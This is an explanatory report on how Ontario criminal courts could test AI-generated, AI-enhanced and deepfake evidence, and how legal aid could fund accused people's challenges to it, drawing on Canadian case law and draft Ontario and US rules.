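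The Commission's two-stage plan is the best available choice, as long as the first stage doesn't become permanent. Ontario could start by giving the Inspector General clear AI standards to enforce and a small technical team. The legislation should set a date for the new body to open, extend its authority to the Attorney General's ministry and let it suspend a system that fails a test. The bodies that now handle complaints about officers, privacy and discrimination could keep doing so, using technical evidence from the new body.

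## How should AI evidence be tested in a criminal trial?

Canada has no rules of evidence written specifically for AI, so criminal courts test AI evidence with the rules they use for documents, recordings and experts. In Recommendations 21 to 24, the Law Commission of Ontario proposes dedicated rules for evidence that AI has created or enhanced, in investigations as well as in court. According to So, a joint Federal-Provincial Criminal AI Evidence Rules Committee would consult and recommend basic safeguards.

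### Why the committee has to be joint

Ontario cannot change the federal rules of evidence for criminal trials. These include the Canada Evidence Act, which covers electronic documents and business records, and the Criminal Code's special rules for some evidence, such as breath tests for alcohol.

But federal rules would not work well without the province's help. A federal rule that let the defence compare an enhanced video with the original would achieve nothing if police had deleted the original. Ontario can require local police to keep the original of every recording and log every facial recognition search, and it can tell its Crown prosecutors what to disclose. The Criminal Code also lets courts make their own rules of procedure, so an Ontario court could, for example, require the Crown to give notice of AI evidence before trial.

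Ontario need not wait for the committee before adopting the rules for police and prosecutors, which do not need federal consent.

### How AI can enter a case

Some material is openly AI-generated, meaning the party presenting it admits AI made it. In 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, an Arizona man killed in a road-rage shooting, showed the sentencing judge a video in which an AI version of him addressed his killer. His sister had written the words. Everyone knew the video was artificial, but it could still have moved the judge too much. Canada's Criminal Code lets a judge accept a victim's statement in any manner the court considers appropriate, so a family could try the same thing in Ontario.

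An AI-enhanced recording starts as a real one. Older software brightens or enlarges what a camera captured, while an AI enhancer predicts missing detail based on the images it was trained on. If a face covers only a few pixels, the AI enhancer can produce a sharp face that may not match any real person. The boundary between enhancing and generating is blurry, as the law professor Mary Fan argued in work quoted in the Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025).

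AI analysis offered as proof is a conclusion that software draws from other evidence, such as a match between two faces. Software that interprets mixed DNA samples usually reports a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = chance of this DNA result if the accused contributed ÷ chance of it if an unknown person did

A ratio of 10,000 does not mean there is a 99.99% chance that the accused left the DNA. Suppose that 50,000 other people could have left it and nothing else points to the accused. The odds start at 1 to 50,000, and multiplying them by 10,000 gives 1 to 5, or a chance of about 17%. The ratio also compares only two explanations, and both can be wrong. Neubauer and Thompson borrow an American lawyer's example of someone who comes home to a pillow that the dog has shredded and calculates that a manufacturing defect is 10,000 times more likely to be the cause than burglars.

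A suspected deepfake is a recording or image that one side presents as real and the other says is fake. In 2024, police in the Baltimore area arrested a school athletic director on suspicion of using AI to imitate the principal's voice in a racist rant. Deepfakes also reach court when making them is itself a crime. In *R. v. Larouche* (2023), a Quebec judge sentenced a man who had used the technology to make child sexual abuse material, but nobody disputed what was real.

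Finally, police may follow a lead from AI and never present the AI's output in court. According to Fritsch, Halton police describe their facial recognition as a source of leads, not evidence. This may be the most common way AI affects a criminal case, and admissibility rules do not cover it because the Crown never asks the judge to admit the output.

### Relevance and authenticity

The first requirement is relevance. In *R. v. Arp* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that evidence is relevant if it makes a disputed fact more or less probable, even slightly. Nearly all AI evidence would meet this test, and even a fake video of the accused committing the crime would seem extremely relevant until someone showed it was fake.

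The next requirement is authenticity. Under section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, a party offering an electronic document needs only evidence "capable of supporting a finding" that the document is what the party claims it is. The Ontario Court of Appeal confirmed in *R. v. C.B.* (2019) that this evidence can be circumstantial. The low threshold makes sense for text messages, because trials would take too long if every message needed a forensic examiner, but it does little to keep out cloned voices. A witness who honestly says "that's him, I've known him for years" may be enough to get the recording admitted, and the judge or jury then has to decide whether it is real.

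The Act also presumes that an electronic document is intact if the computer system that stored it was working properly. This is a sensible test of whether a bank's computer has corrupted its records, but an AI enhancer can work as designed and still produce a false face. Courts now often admit electronic records and weigh doubts about them at the end of the trial. Participants in the Toronto roundtable wanted Parliament to change the Act so that judges decide whether AI evidence is reliable before admitting it.

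Judges can be stricter than the statute requires. In *R. v. Aslami* (2021), the Ontario Court of Appeal set aside convictions arising from a firebombing because the trial judge had relied on text and social media messages without examining closely enough whether the accused had sent them. The court told trial judges to assess such evidence rigorously and not to hesitate to seek expert help.

The leading case on video evidence is *R. v. Nikolovski* (1996). A shop clerk could not identify the man who had robbed him, but the trial judge watched the security video and recognised the accused. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and said that a video is admissible once someone establishes that it shows the scene and has not been altered. Read literally, this would exclude every AI-enhanced video. But in *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), Alberta's Court of Appeal required only that a video be a substantially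 accurate and fair depiction. That test is better for ordinary changes of file format, but judges must decide how much invented detail is too much. A judge who identifies an accused from an enhanced video, as the judge in *Nikolovski* did from an ordinary one, may be relying on facial features that the software invented.

### When software gives an opinion

Canadian courts are much stricter with experts. Under *R. v. Mohan* (1994), expert evidence must be relevant and necessary, come from a properly qualified expert, and not break any other rule of evidence. In *White Burgess* (2015), the Supreme Court added a second step, in which the judge weighs the benefits of the evidence against its risks. Following *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000), judges give novel science extra scrutiny, considering whether the technique has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it is wrong and whether the field accepts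 it. They decide admissibility in a voir dire, a hearing within the trial that the jury does not attend.

These are good questions to ask about AI because they would reveal, for example, that a vendor had never tested its face-matching software on blurred images. In *R. v. Trochym* (2007), which concerned memories recovered under hypnosis, the Supreme Court also held that judges should re-examine an accepted technique when there are new doubts about it. A defence lawyer could use that reasoning when a vendor replaces an algorithm that courts have already approved.

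But a court applies these tests only if it treats the evidence as expert opinion. In *R. v. Hamilton* (2011), the Ontario Court of Appeal let witnesses from phone companies explain which towers a phone had probably used, without treating this as expert opinion. It regarded how phone networks operate as uncontroversial fact. A prosecutor could similarly describe a facial recognition match as a computer's routine output. Neubauer and Thompson noted that courts have relaxed their scrutiny of phone towers and breath machines after extensive study and regulation, which AI tools have not had.

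Breath tests are a possible model. Under the Criminal Code, results from an approved machine are conclusive proof of a driver's blood alcohol if the operator follows set steps. Participants in the roundtable suggested that a public body could certify AI tools in a similar way, so that courts could presume them reliable. This would avoid a lot of repeated argument, but certification suits some tools better than others. A breath machine measures one substance under controlled conditions, while the accuracy of a face search depends on the light, the camera angle and whose photos are in the database. Certification could establish that the software works on good images, but an accused person should still be able to argue that it failed on a bad one.

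### Weighing value against prejudice

A judge can exclude Crown evidence, even if it is relevant and authentic, when its prejudicial effect outweighs its probative value, which is how much it helps to prove something. In *R. v. Seaboyer* (1991), the Supreme Court set a higher bar for excluding defence evidence. The prejudice must substantially outweigh the probative value, because excluding defence evidence could lead to the conviction of an innocent person.

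This test handles openly artificial material fairly well. A judge could refuse to show a jury a lifelike AI reconstruction of a stabbing when a diagram would explain the same facts with less emotion. The test is less suited to deepfakes. The Law Commission of Ontario argued in 2025 that the balance concerns good and bad chains of reasoning, whereas the problem with a possible fake is whether it is reliable at all. This is mostly right, because a genuine confession on video has enormous value, so a judge who assumes the video is genuine will nearly always admit it. But Canadian judges do not always make that assumption. In *R. v. Hart* (2014), which concerned confessions to undercover officers posing as gangsters, the Supreme Court counted a confession's reliability as part of its value. Judges could reason the same way about recordings without waiting for a new rule.

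### Disclosure and trade secrets

The Crown's duty to disclose under *R. v. Stinchcombe* covers relevant material that it does not plan to use at trial. It therefore covers leads generated by AI, which the admissibility rules do not. In *R. v. McNeil* (2009), the Supreme Court confirmed that police must give the Crown what they gathered while investigating the accused. That should include any list of facial recognition candidates and the analyst's notes.

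The duty is much weaker for information about the software itself. In *R. v. Gubbins* (2018), drivers accused of impaired driving wanted the maintenance records of the breath machines that had tested them. The Supreme Court held that these records were not part of the investigation, so the drivers had to apply for them separately and show that they were likely to be relevant, which they failed to do. A prosecutor could argue that a vendor's test results are equivalent to maintenance records. The defence could reasonably reply that the Court relied partly on expert evidence that a breath machine's own checks reveal whether it is working, and that a face search has no such checks.

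If the vendor holds the records, it can also argue that source code or training data is a trade secret. Police can claim that disclosure would reveal an investigative technique. A judge can often address the vendor's concern by letting a defence expert examine the material in confidence. In 2017, an American federal judge went further and unsealed the source code of DNA software that New York City's crime laboratory had used, after a defence expert found problems in it.

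The defence sometimes needs other information more than it needs source code. A neural network's code may reveal little about why the software picked one face, but rerunning the search with a slightly different image could show how fragile the match was. Fritsch listed what disclosure of an AI system might include, from training data to old versions of the software, and current law does not specify which of these the Crown must provide. Neubauer and Thompson want courts to treat all AI evidence the prosecution relies on, at any stage, as part of the investigation, so that the Crown has to disclose it without a separate application.

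### One case from search to trial

In this invented case, a man robs a shop at night. Police run a still from the security video through facial recognition software, which returns ten candidates, and an analyst picks the fourth. A detective puts that candidate's photograph in a line-up, and the shopkeeper chooses it. Police get a warrant, search the candidate's flat and find a common black jacket. At trial, the Crown plays a version of the video that an AI tool has sharpened.

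| Step | What the defence needs | Does current law secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | The image police searched with, all ten candidates and their scores, the threshold, the software version and the analyst's notes | Mostly, if the Crown knows about the search, but the vendor's test results may need a separate application |
| Line-up | The photographs, the instructions to the shopkeeper, a recording, and the fact that software had chosen the suspect | Yes for the line-up itself, but its link to the software can stay hidden |
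| Warrant | What the officer told the judge about the match and its weaknesses | Only partly, because courts review warrants on narrow grounds |
| Enhanced video | The original, the software and its settings, every version it produced, and time to test them | The original, yes, but there is no specific rule on the rest |

Testing this evidence depends on someone disclosing the search. If the Crown's file begins with the line-up, the shopkeeper will appear to have identified a man found through ordinary detective work. Nobody would ask about the other nine candidates, one of whom might be the robber.

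*State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey robbery case, followed almost the same sequence. A search by New York police produced a possible match, and two witnesses then picked Francisco Arteaga from photographs. Arteaga could request details of the software only because he knew about the search. The trial judge refused, but an appeal court ordered the prosecution to provide the details, including the software's error rates and the other possible matches. The ruling does not bind Canadian courts, but its reasoning is close to *Stinchcombe*.

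Disclosure alone would not keep the line-up out of evidence. Canadian judges usually admit a flawed line-up but give it less weight, and they warn juries that honest witnesses can be wrong. A judge here should add that the line-up gave little independent support to the match, as in the Robert Williams case in Detroit.

Warrants are the weakest point in the testing of AI evidence. An officer who applies for a warrant must be full, frank and fair, but defence lawyers told the roundtable that this officer may not know a colleague used AI. When the defence challenges a warrant, the reviewing judge considers only whether the first judge could have granted it. The reviewing judge removes unreliable information from the application only if the officer knew or should have known that it was wrong. Neubauer and Thompson concluded that a bad facial recognition match could therefore survive a challenge.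 A simple rule requiring police to label AI leads in their notes would help, because the label would stay with the lead as it passed between officers.

The defence would want an expert to compare the enhanced video with the original frame by frame. The Criminal Code generally requires 30 days' notice of an expert witness. The defence would get that notice if the Crown called a forensic video examiner, but might not if a detective simply told the court that he had "cleaned up" the video.

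### Ontario's draft civil rules

Ontario is further along with civil cases. The Civil Rules Committee, which makes procedural rules under the Courts of Justice Act and is separate from the Attorney General's ministry, according to the Ontario Courts' *Civil Rules Committee* page, published four proposals on AI evidence in July 2025. They would:

- define artificial intelligence
- make a party that offers AI-generated evidence name the software, describe the kinds of data that trained it, and show that its results are valid and reliable
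- exclude evidence that is believable but could reasonably be fake, unless its value exceeds its prejudicial effect
- hold AI output that resembles expert opinion to the *Mohan* test, with extra requirements for reliable data and methods

The Law Commission of Ontario supported all four but wanted changes. It asked for copies of both the original and the enhanced recording, disclosure early enough for the other side to find an expert, and an audit for bias when AI is used as an expert. For possible fakes, it preferred a direct test of whether the evidence was reliable enough to put before the court.

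Its suggestion that the disclosure rule cover evidence "generated or modified by a computer system" would go too far. Taken literally, that wording includes almost any cropped digital photograph. Modern phones also process pictures with AI as they take them. A more workable rule would cover changes that could affect something the parties dispute, such as a face, a number plate or the order of events.

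The committee has since revised its proposals heavily and sent them to the Attorney General. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that they now have two main parts. When a party admits that AI produced its evidence, a judge may order it to provide details of the system, the training data and the prompts, along with proof that the output is reliable. If the court finds that a party has presented AI-generated material without saying so, the material would be presumed inadmissible. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, expected the revised text in November 2026.

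The draft treats prompts sensibly. A lawyer's prompts may reveal strategy, so parties would not automatically have to disclose them, but a judge could refuse to admit the output without them. Lauwers gave the example of asking AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or instead to compare the employee's lack of productivity. The second wording makes an unfavourable answer about the same employee more likely.

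The new deepfake rule seems weaker than the 2025 version, under which a reasonable possibility of fakery was enough to put the burden on the party offering the evidence. According to Lauwers, the revised draft requires the court to find first that AI made the material, which is the hardest thing to prove about a good deepfake.

A Toronto lawyers' organisation questioned the need for the proposed rules and asked how they would fit with existing guidelines and a wider overhaul of civil procedure, according to Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*. Ontario did change its civil rules in August 2026, but the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026) addressed a different problem by amending what lawyers must certify about their citations and quotations.

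### The stalled American rule

The United States has been drafting a similar rule for its federal courts. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine output that a party presents without an expert witness. Law360's *AI-Generated Evidence Rule Making Way To Public Comment* (2025) gives the example of a program's analysis of whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar. The output would have to meet any reliability test that a human expert would have to meet before giving the same opinion. The party offering it would need to show that it is based on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the methods were reliably applied to the case.

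The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, according to a law firm's summary (Eckert Seamans, *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, including some from the Justice Department and public defenders (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Meeting Agenda*, 2026). On 7 May 2026, the committee decided to revise its draft rather than proceed for now, its chair reported (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

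Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 argue that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny (American College of Trial Lawyers, *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, objected that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026). This concern is serious because a rule explaining how to admit machine output without an expert could persuade lawyers that they do not need one, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine.

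The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law calculated in May, in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), that the rule could not take effect for more than three years even if the committee revived it. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the whole AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

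A separate American draft deals with deepfakes. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the party objecting to a recording would first have to make a threshold showing that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to prove that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than American courts normally require. This two-step test is a good compromise because it stops people from casting doubt on real recordings just by calling them deepfakes, but does not require them to fully prove that a recording is fake.

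### What would not carry over to criminal trials

Civil rules mostly treat the two sides alike, but in criminal law the accused has a right to silence and usually has no duty to show the Crown the defence's evidence before trial. A rule that made every party disclose its AI tools and prompts could force defence lawyers to reveal how they were preparing. It would be much less troubling for police, because their searches and prompts are part of an investigation that the Crown already has to disclose.

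A presumption against admitting suspected fakes would also need separate versions for the defence and the Crown. Suppose an accused man has a phone video that shows him across town at the time of the crime, and the Crown says AI may have made it. Excluding the video because he cannot prove it is real could lead to an innocent man's conviction, and it would be hard to reconcile with *Seaboyer*. The Crown could fairly face a higher standard for its own recordings.

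Timing is another obstacle, because civil parties have months to exchange documents, while a bail hearing may take place the day after an arrest. Both the Ontario draft and Rule 707 apply to evidence that a party puts before the court, so neither would reveal a facial recognition lead that the Crown left out. Criminal rules therefore have to start earlier, with the records that police make.

### Can judges adapt the rules they have?

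Some Canadian academics think the common law is flexible enough to deal with AI if judges and lawyers learn how it works. The best-known decision on AI-enhanced video supports their view. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington State murder case, the defence wanted to show the jury a phone video of the shooting that a video editor had sharpened with AI. The prosecution's forensic expert explained that the software had added and changed detail. The judge excluded the enhanced video but let the jury watch the original. He applied an old test of whether specialists generally accept a technique, and he worried that a side dispute about the software would distract the jury.

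Judges have also caught fakes without a special rule. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California civil case, a judge noticed that a supposed witness on video had an oddly flat voice and a face that barely moved. She found that the video was a deepfake and threw out the lawsuit. But this was a crude fake, and judges cannot rely on spotting better ones.

Results can depend heavily on the judge. In the 2021 murder trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin, the defence objected that using a tablet to zoom in on a video might alter it. The judge told prosecutors to prove that it did not. They could not find an expert during a short break, so they showed the clip without zooming. Ordinary zooming is far less likely than generative AI to invent a face, and a written rule could have distinguished the two in advance.

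Ontario also has reason to doubt that trials will expose bad science. The pathologist Charles Smith testified in a series of child death cases, and courts convicted innocent people even though defence lawyers cross-examined him and rules on expert evidence already existed. Tammy Marquardt spent 13 years in prison after Smith testified that her son had probably been strangled or smothered.

Fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment without ever being tested in court. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a federal informant supplied fabricated audio and video that led to someone's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a public reason, and the fabrication was revealed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings, and the public record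 contains no ruling on whether they were authentic. Better admissibility rules would not have helped, because the case ended before anyone applied them.

The court in *Puloka* could test the AI evidence well because the defence disclosed that it had used AI, the original recording still existed and the prosecution had an expert. Judges can probably adapt the tests for relevance, expertise and prejudice under those conditions, but they cannot do so if they do not know that the evidence came from AI. New rules would therefore do the most good where Canadian law now has none. Police should have to label leads that came from AI and keep originals, and the Crown should have to give the defence early notice of any AI that helped to identify the accused or changed a recording. Neubauer and Thompson also thought that written notice requirements for AI evidence deserved consideration.

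## How could an accused person challenge AI evidence in practice?

Better disclosure rules would help an accused person only if a lawyer had time to read what the Crown disclosed and money to have an expert check it. Recommendations 25 to 29 deal with this problem. The Law Commission of Ontario wants accused people and their lawyers to have "meaningful access to justice" in AI cases, and the province's justice institutions to be better equipped to handle them.

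According to So, the Ministry of the Attorney General would give Legal Aid Ontario more money and other resources to help defence lawyers respond to AI evidence. Legal Aid Ontario would also set up an AI Centre of Excellence to:

- train lawyers in the law and procedure on AI in criminal justice
- set standards of competence for AI legal research and advocacy
- research AI issues and cases
- support test cases, for individuals and on systemic problems

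### What a challenge would cost

Suppose police identify a man through facial recognition and his lawyer wants the judge to exclude the match. The hours in this table and the expert's rate of $250 an hour are invented. The lawyer's rate is $126.35 an hour, the lowest that Legal Aid Ontario paid from April 2025.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether police used AI | 6 lawyer hours | $758 |
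| Apply for the vendor's test results and other technical records | 18 lawyer hours | $2,274 |
| Have an expert examine the match and write a report | 30 expert hours | $7,500 |
| Prepare and argue the motion | 36 lawyer hours | $4,549 |
| Total | 90 hours | $15,081 |

Legal Aid Ontario usually pays for a private lawyer by issuing a certificate for the case. McPhail and colleagues reported that it issued 56,207 certificates in 2022–23, at an average cost of $1,674. This one motion would therefore cost about nine times as much as an average case.

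Finding out that AI was used is the cheapest step, but an accused person can't challenge the evidence without it. Duty counsel, the legal aid lawyers who help people at the courthouse, told the Toronto roundtable that they often get 10 to 15 minutes to read the file before a bail hearing. Fritsch reported that some files come with a vague warning that AI "may have been used" to prepare them, but a lawyer can't do much with that warning in so little time.

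### What legal aid pays for now

Legal Aid Ontario (2025) raised the income limit for criminal certificates to $45,440 for families of up to four people, effective 31 March 2025. The limit is $50,803 for larger families, and a family's assets must be below $15,000, according to its *You may be eligible for free legal help*. A single person who earns $50,000 would have to pay the $15,081 for the motion himself.

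To get a legal aid certificate for a trial, an accused person must have a low income and be likely to go to jail if convicted. Someone charged with a first shoplifting offence because software misidentified them may therefore get help from duty counsel but no lawyer to fight the charge at trial.

The amount of help then depends on the stage of the case:

- **Bail.** Lawyers who bill by the hour can claim four or five hours for a hearing. Others get a fixed fee of about $780 to $880.
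- **Guilty pleas.** The fee is usually fixed, at between $250 and $1,500, so a lawyer who spends two days investigating an algorithm earns no more than one who does not.
- **Trials.** Lawyers bill by the hour up to a maximum that depends mainly on the charge and the length of the case.
- **Expensive cases.** Legal Aid Ontario can set a special budget when costs are likely to be between $8,000 and $20,000, but only for certain offences and once the court has scheduled a trial or preliminary inquiry. A separate programme covers cases above $20,000.

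The hypothetical motion would fit within the special budget for mid-sized cases, so legal aid could already pay for some serious challenges. But the money comes too late for someone deciding whether to plead guilty before they have a trial date. Lawyers without a special budget can ask for extra payment afterwards, but Legal Aid Ontario grants it only in exceptional circumstances. Few lawyers will spend weeks on unfamiliar software if they may not get paid.

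A bail hearing is a poor place to challenge AI evidence. The rules of evidence are looser than at trial, the presiding justice cannot exclude evidence under the Charter, and an adjournment to find an expert could keep the accused in jail. Roundtable participants feared that people with high AI risk scores would plead guilty to avoid longer detention.

### Why so few cases test the technology

Most criminal cases end without a trial. In the years just before the pandemic, about 60% of cases in Canada's adult criminal courts ended in a finding of guilt, mostly after guilty pleas, according to Statistics Canada. About a third ended when the Crown stayed or withdrew the charges, and about 4% ended in acquittal. Most cases funded by Legal Aid Ontario's criminal certificates also end in guilty pleas.

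Even at trial, the Crown may never present the AI's output, because police may have used it only as a lead. If the defence mounts a strong challenge, the Crown can drop the evidence or offer a better plea deal. A defence lawyer has to put the client's interests first, so she should recommend a good offer even if accepting it means no judge rules on the software. If a judge of the Ontario Court of Justice excludes AI evidence, the ruling does not bind other judges of that court.

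Britain's Horizon scandal is an extreme example of how long this can go on. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, based on figures from accounting software called Horizon. Many pleaded guilty, and many later said investigators had told them that nobody else was having problems. Seema Misra challenged the software at her 2010 trial with the help of an expert, but the jury convicted her. A court did not rule in detail that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls until 2019, in a civil case brought by 555 claimants. Horizon was not AI, but errors in a police service's facial recognition software could also be scattered across cases, with each accused person seeing only one.

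### What a test case adds

A test case is one that lawyers choose and fund because the result could help many people. They can look for an accused person whose case depends on the software, gather expert evidence and take the case to an appeal court, whose ruling binds trial judges across the province. McPhail and colleagues warned that choosing a case with "bad facts" can lead to bad law, for example when the accused is obviously guilty and the court can see the technology's benefits but not its risks.

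A successful challenge to evidence in one case can expose problems that affect many others. In 2014, Ontario's Court of Appeal overturned Tamara Broomfield's convictions for giving her young son cocaine, after a toxicologist disputed the hair test used against her. The test came from Motherisk, a laboratory at a Toronto children's hospital that had tested more than 16,000 people for child protection agencies. A provincial review then found that Motherisk's hair tests were inadequate and unreliable for use in court.

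Legal Aid Ontario already has a small test case programme. In 2022–23 it funded 31 cases with budgets totalling $459,732, or about $14,800 each, which is slightly less than the hypothetical motion would cost before any appeal. The programme can fund only individuals, so a civil liberties group could not use it to challenge live facial recognition on behalf of everyone who walks past a camera.

Test cases are also slow, and winning one may not change what police do. Jeffrey Ewert's challenge to prison risk tools took 18 years. In *R. v. Golden* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada restricted strip searches, but McPhail and colleagues cited evidence of "chronic non-compliance by some police services". The new centre should therefore track whether police obey a ruling, and should report breaches to whoever inspects the police.

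### A specialist defence unit in New York

New York City's Legal Aid Society, a non-profit with more than 2,000 staff that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, has a small DNA unit of specialist lawyers. The unit's best-known challenge was to the Forensic Statistical Tool, software that the city's crime laboratory began using in 2011 to interpret mixed DNA samples.

In *People v. Collins* (2015), lawyers from the society persuaded a Brooklyn judge to exclude results from the software and from a method for testing very small samples. The hearing stretched over about two years, which few lawyers with an ordinary caseload could have managed. Other judges, who were free to disagree, kept admitting the evidence. The laboratory replaced the software in 2017, after using it in about 1,350 cases, by ProPublica's count. It took until 2020 for New York's highest court to rule, in *People v.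 Williams*, that a trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted these methods. The court still upheld Williams's conviction because the other evidence was strong.

This is decent evidence that a specialist unit can win a challenge that individual lawyers would probably avoid. It doesn't show that the unit caused the laboratory to change its software, since laboratories elsewhere were moving to the same replacement. It also suggests that Ontario's centre would need lawyers who can appear in court or work alongside the lawyer on the case, because training and research memos alone would not have been enough for a two-year hearing.

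Ontario already has some of the support an accused person would need to challenge AI evidence. In 2011, after the inquiry into the pathologist Charles Smith, Legal Aid Ontario created a panel of qualified lawyers for the most complex cases and paid them a higher rate, which is now $186.44 an hour. It also pays for mentoring and has kept a list of experts who can help lawyers challenge forensic science. The centre could add AI experts to that list fairly cheaply. Competence standards need more care, because a demanding test could leave small northern towns with no lawyer allowed to take an AI case.

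### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Duty counsel helped 630,062 accused people in 2022–23, 11% more than the year before. If duty counsel have only ten minutes to read a bail file, one could reasonably ask why the province should pay for AI specialists first.

Defence lawyers can also disprove a false facial recognition match with ordinary evidence, without anyone examining the software. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a facial recognition search, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. His Legal Aid Society lawyers used phone location data to show that he had been miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case, so it produced no ruling on how police use the software.

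The best reply is that specialist knowledge, unlike a lawyer's time in court, can be shared. Suppose the centre cost $2 million a year, an invented figure. That money would buy about 17 extra minutes of a lawyer's time per case if it were divided among 56,207 certificates. But it could also pay for about 20 more duty counsel at $100,000 each, which would make a real difference in a few busy bail courts.

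Both needs are real, and the province should not pay for one by cutting the other. That could happen, since Ontario cut Legal Aid Ontario's provincial funding by about 30% in 2019. A sensible start would be a small team that any defence lawyer can call, plus a few paid hours to investigate whenever AI appears in the Crown's file. Legal Aid Ontario could then count the requests and expand the team if demand justified it.

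### Would good regulation make challenges rare?

If Ontario tested AI tools before police used them, defence lawyers would have less to challenge. Roundtable participants thought certified tools would especially help people with no lawyer or with limited legal aid.

That is probably right for routine tools, but even a certified tool can produce a bad match if an analyst breaks the rules. McPhail and colleagues cited a comparison of four countries which found that even formal rules on the reliability of expert evidence made little difference, because courts did not enforce them rigorously. Someone has to notice the problem and raise it, and although a regulator may find a fault across hundreds of searches, it does not represent the accused.

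The inquiry into Motherisk discussed another option, a Justice and Science Commission whose experts would publish reports on forensic methods. Courts could use the reports without calling a witness, so an accused person would not have to pay for an expert on a tool's general reliability. Some people the inquiry consulted doubted that a state-funded body would be independent enough to judge other parts of the state. Defence lawyers would still need money to dispute the commission's findings.

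Stronger institutions could make some challenges unnecessary. A Crown prosecutor who understands that a line-up based on a face search is weak evidence can drop the case before the defence spends anything. Judges also need training to decide whether a tool is reliable, as the inquiry into Smith's work recommended for forensic science generally. If regulation and training worked well, the centre would have fewer cases and could shrink. Ontario does not yet have that regulation or a record of reliable tools, so it is too early to assume challenges will be rare.

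### AI as a tool for the defence

Defence lawyers could use AI themselves, and they may gain more from it than the Crown does because they have fewer staff. Having a lawyer watch 60 hours of police video at normal speed would cost $7,581 at the legal aid rate above. Software can transcribe the recordings in much less time and find every mention of a knife or a red car. American public defenders already use products such as JusticeText for this.

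Searching is safer than summarising, but a search can still miss relevant passages. Suppose a file contains 20 passages that help the accused and the software has a 95% chance of finding each one. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A lawyer should still read the main witnesses' statements in full and watch the arrest footage, since a transcript won't record gestures, such as an officer pointing at one photograph in a line-up.

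Confidentiality is another problem. Disclosure can include medical records and victims' names, and lawyers often receive it on condition that they do not share it. Pasting it into a free chatbot could breach that condition. Crown prosecutors can use Microsoft Copilot with pre-approved prompts, according to CBA National Magazine, while a defence lawyer working alone has to choose a product and check its terms herself. Legal Aid Ontario could negotiate one secure licence for all the lawyers it pays.

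The defence also needs access to tools that detect fakes. Participants in the Toronto roundtable watched a demonstration of software that a company or laboratory was developing for a Canadian police force to spot deepfakes and other AI-altered evidence. They agreed that the state should not have a monopoly on such tools. If police say a recording is genuine because their software found nothing wrong, the defence needs to be able to run its own test on the original file.
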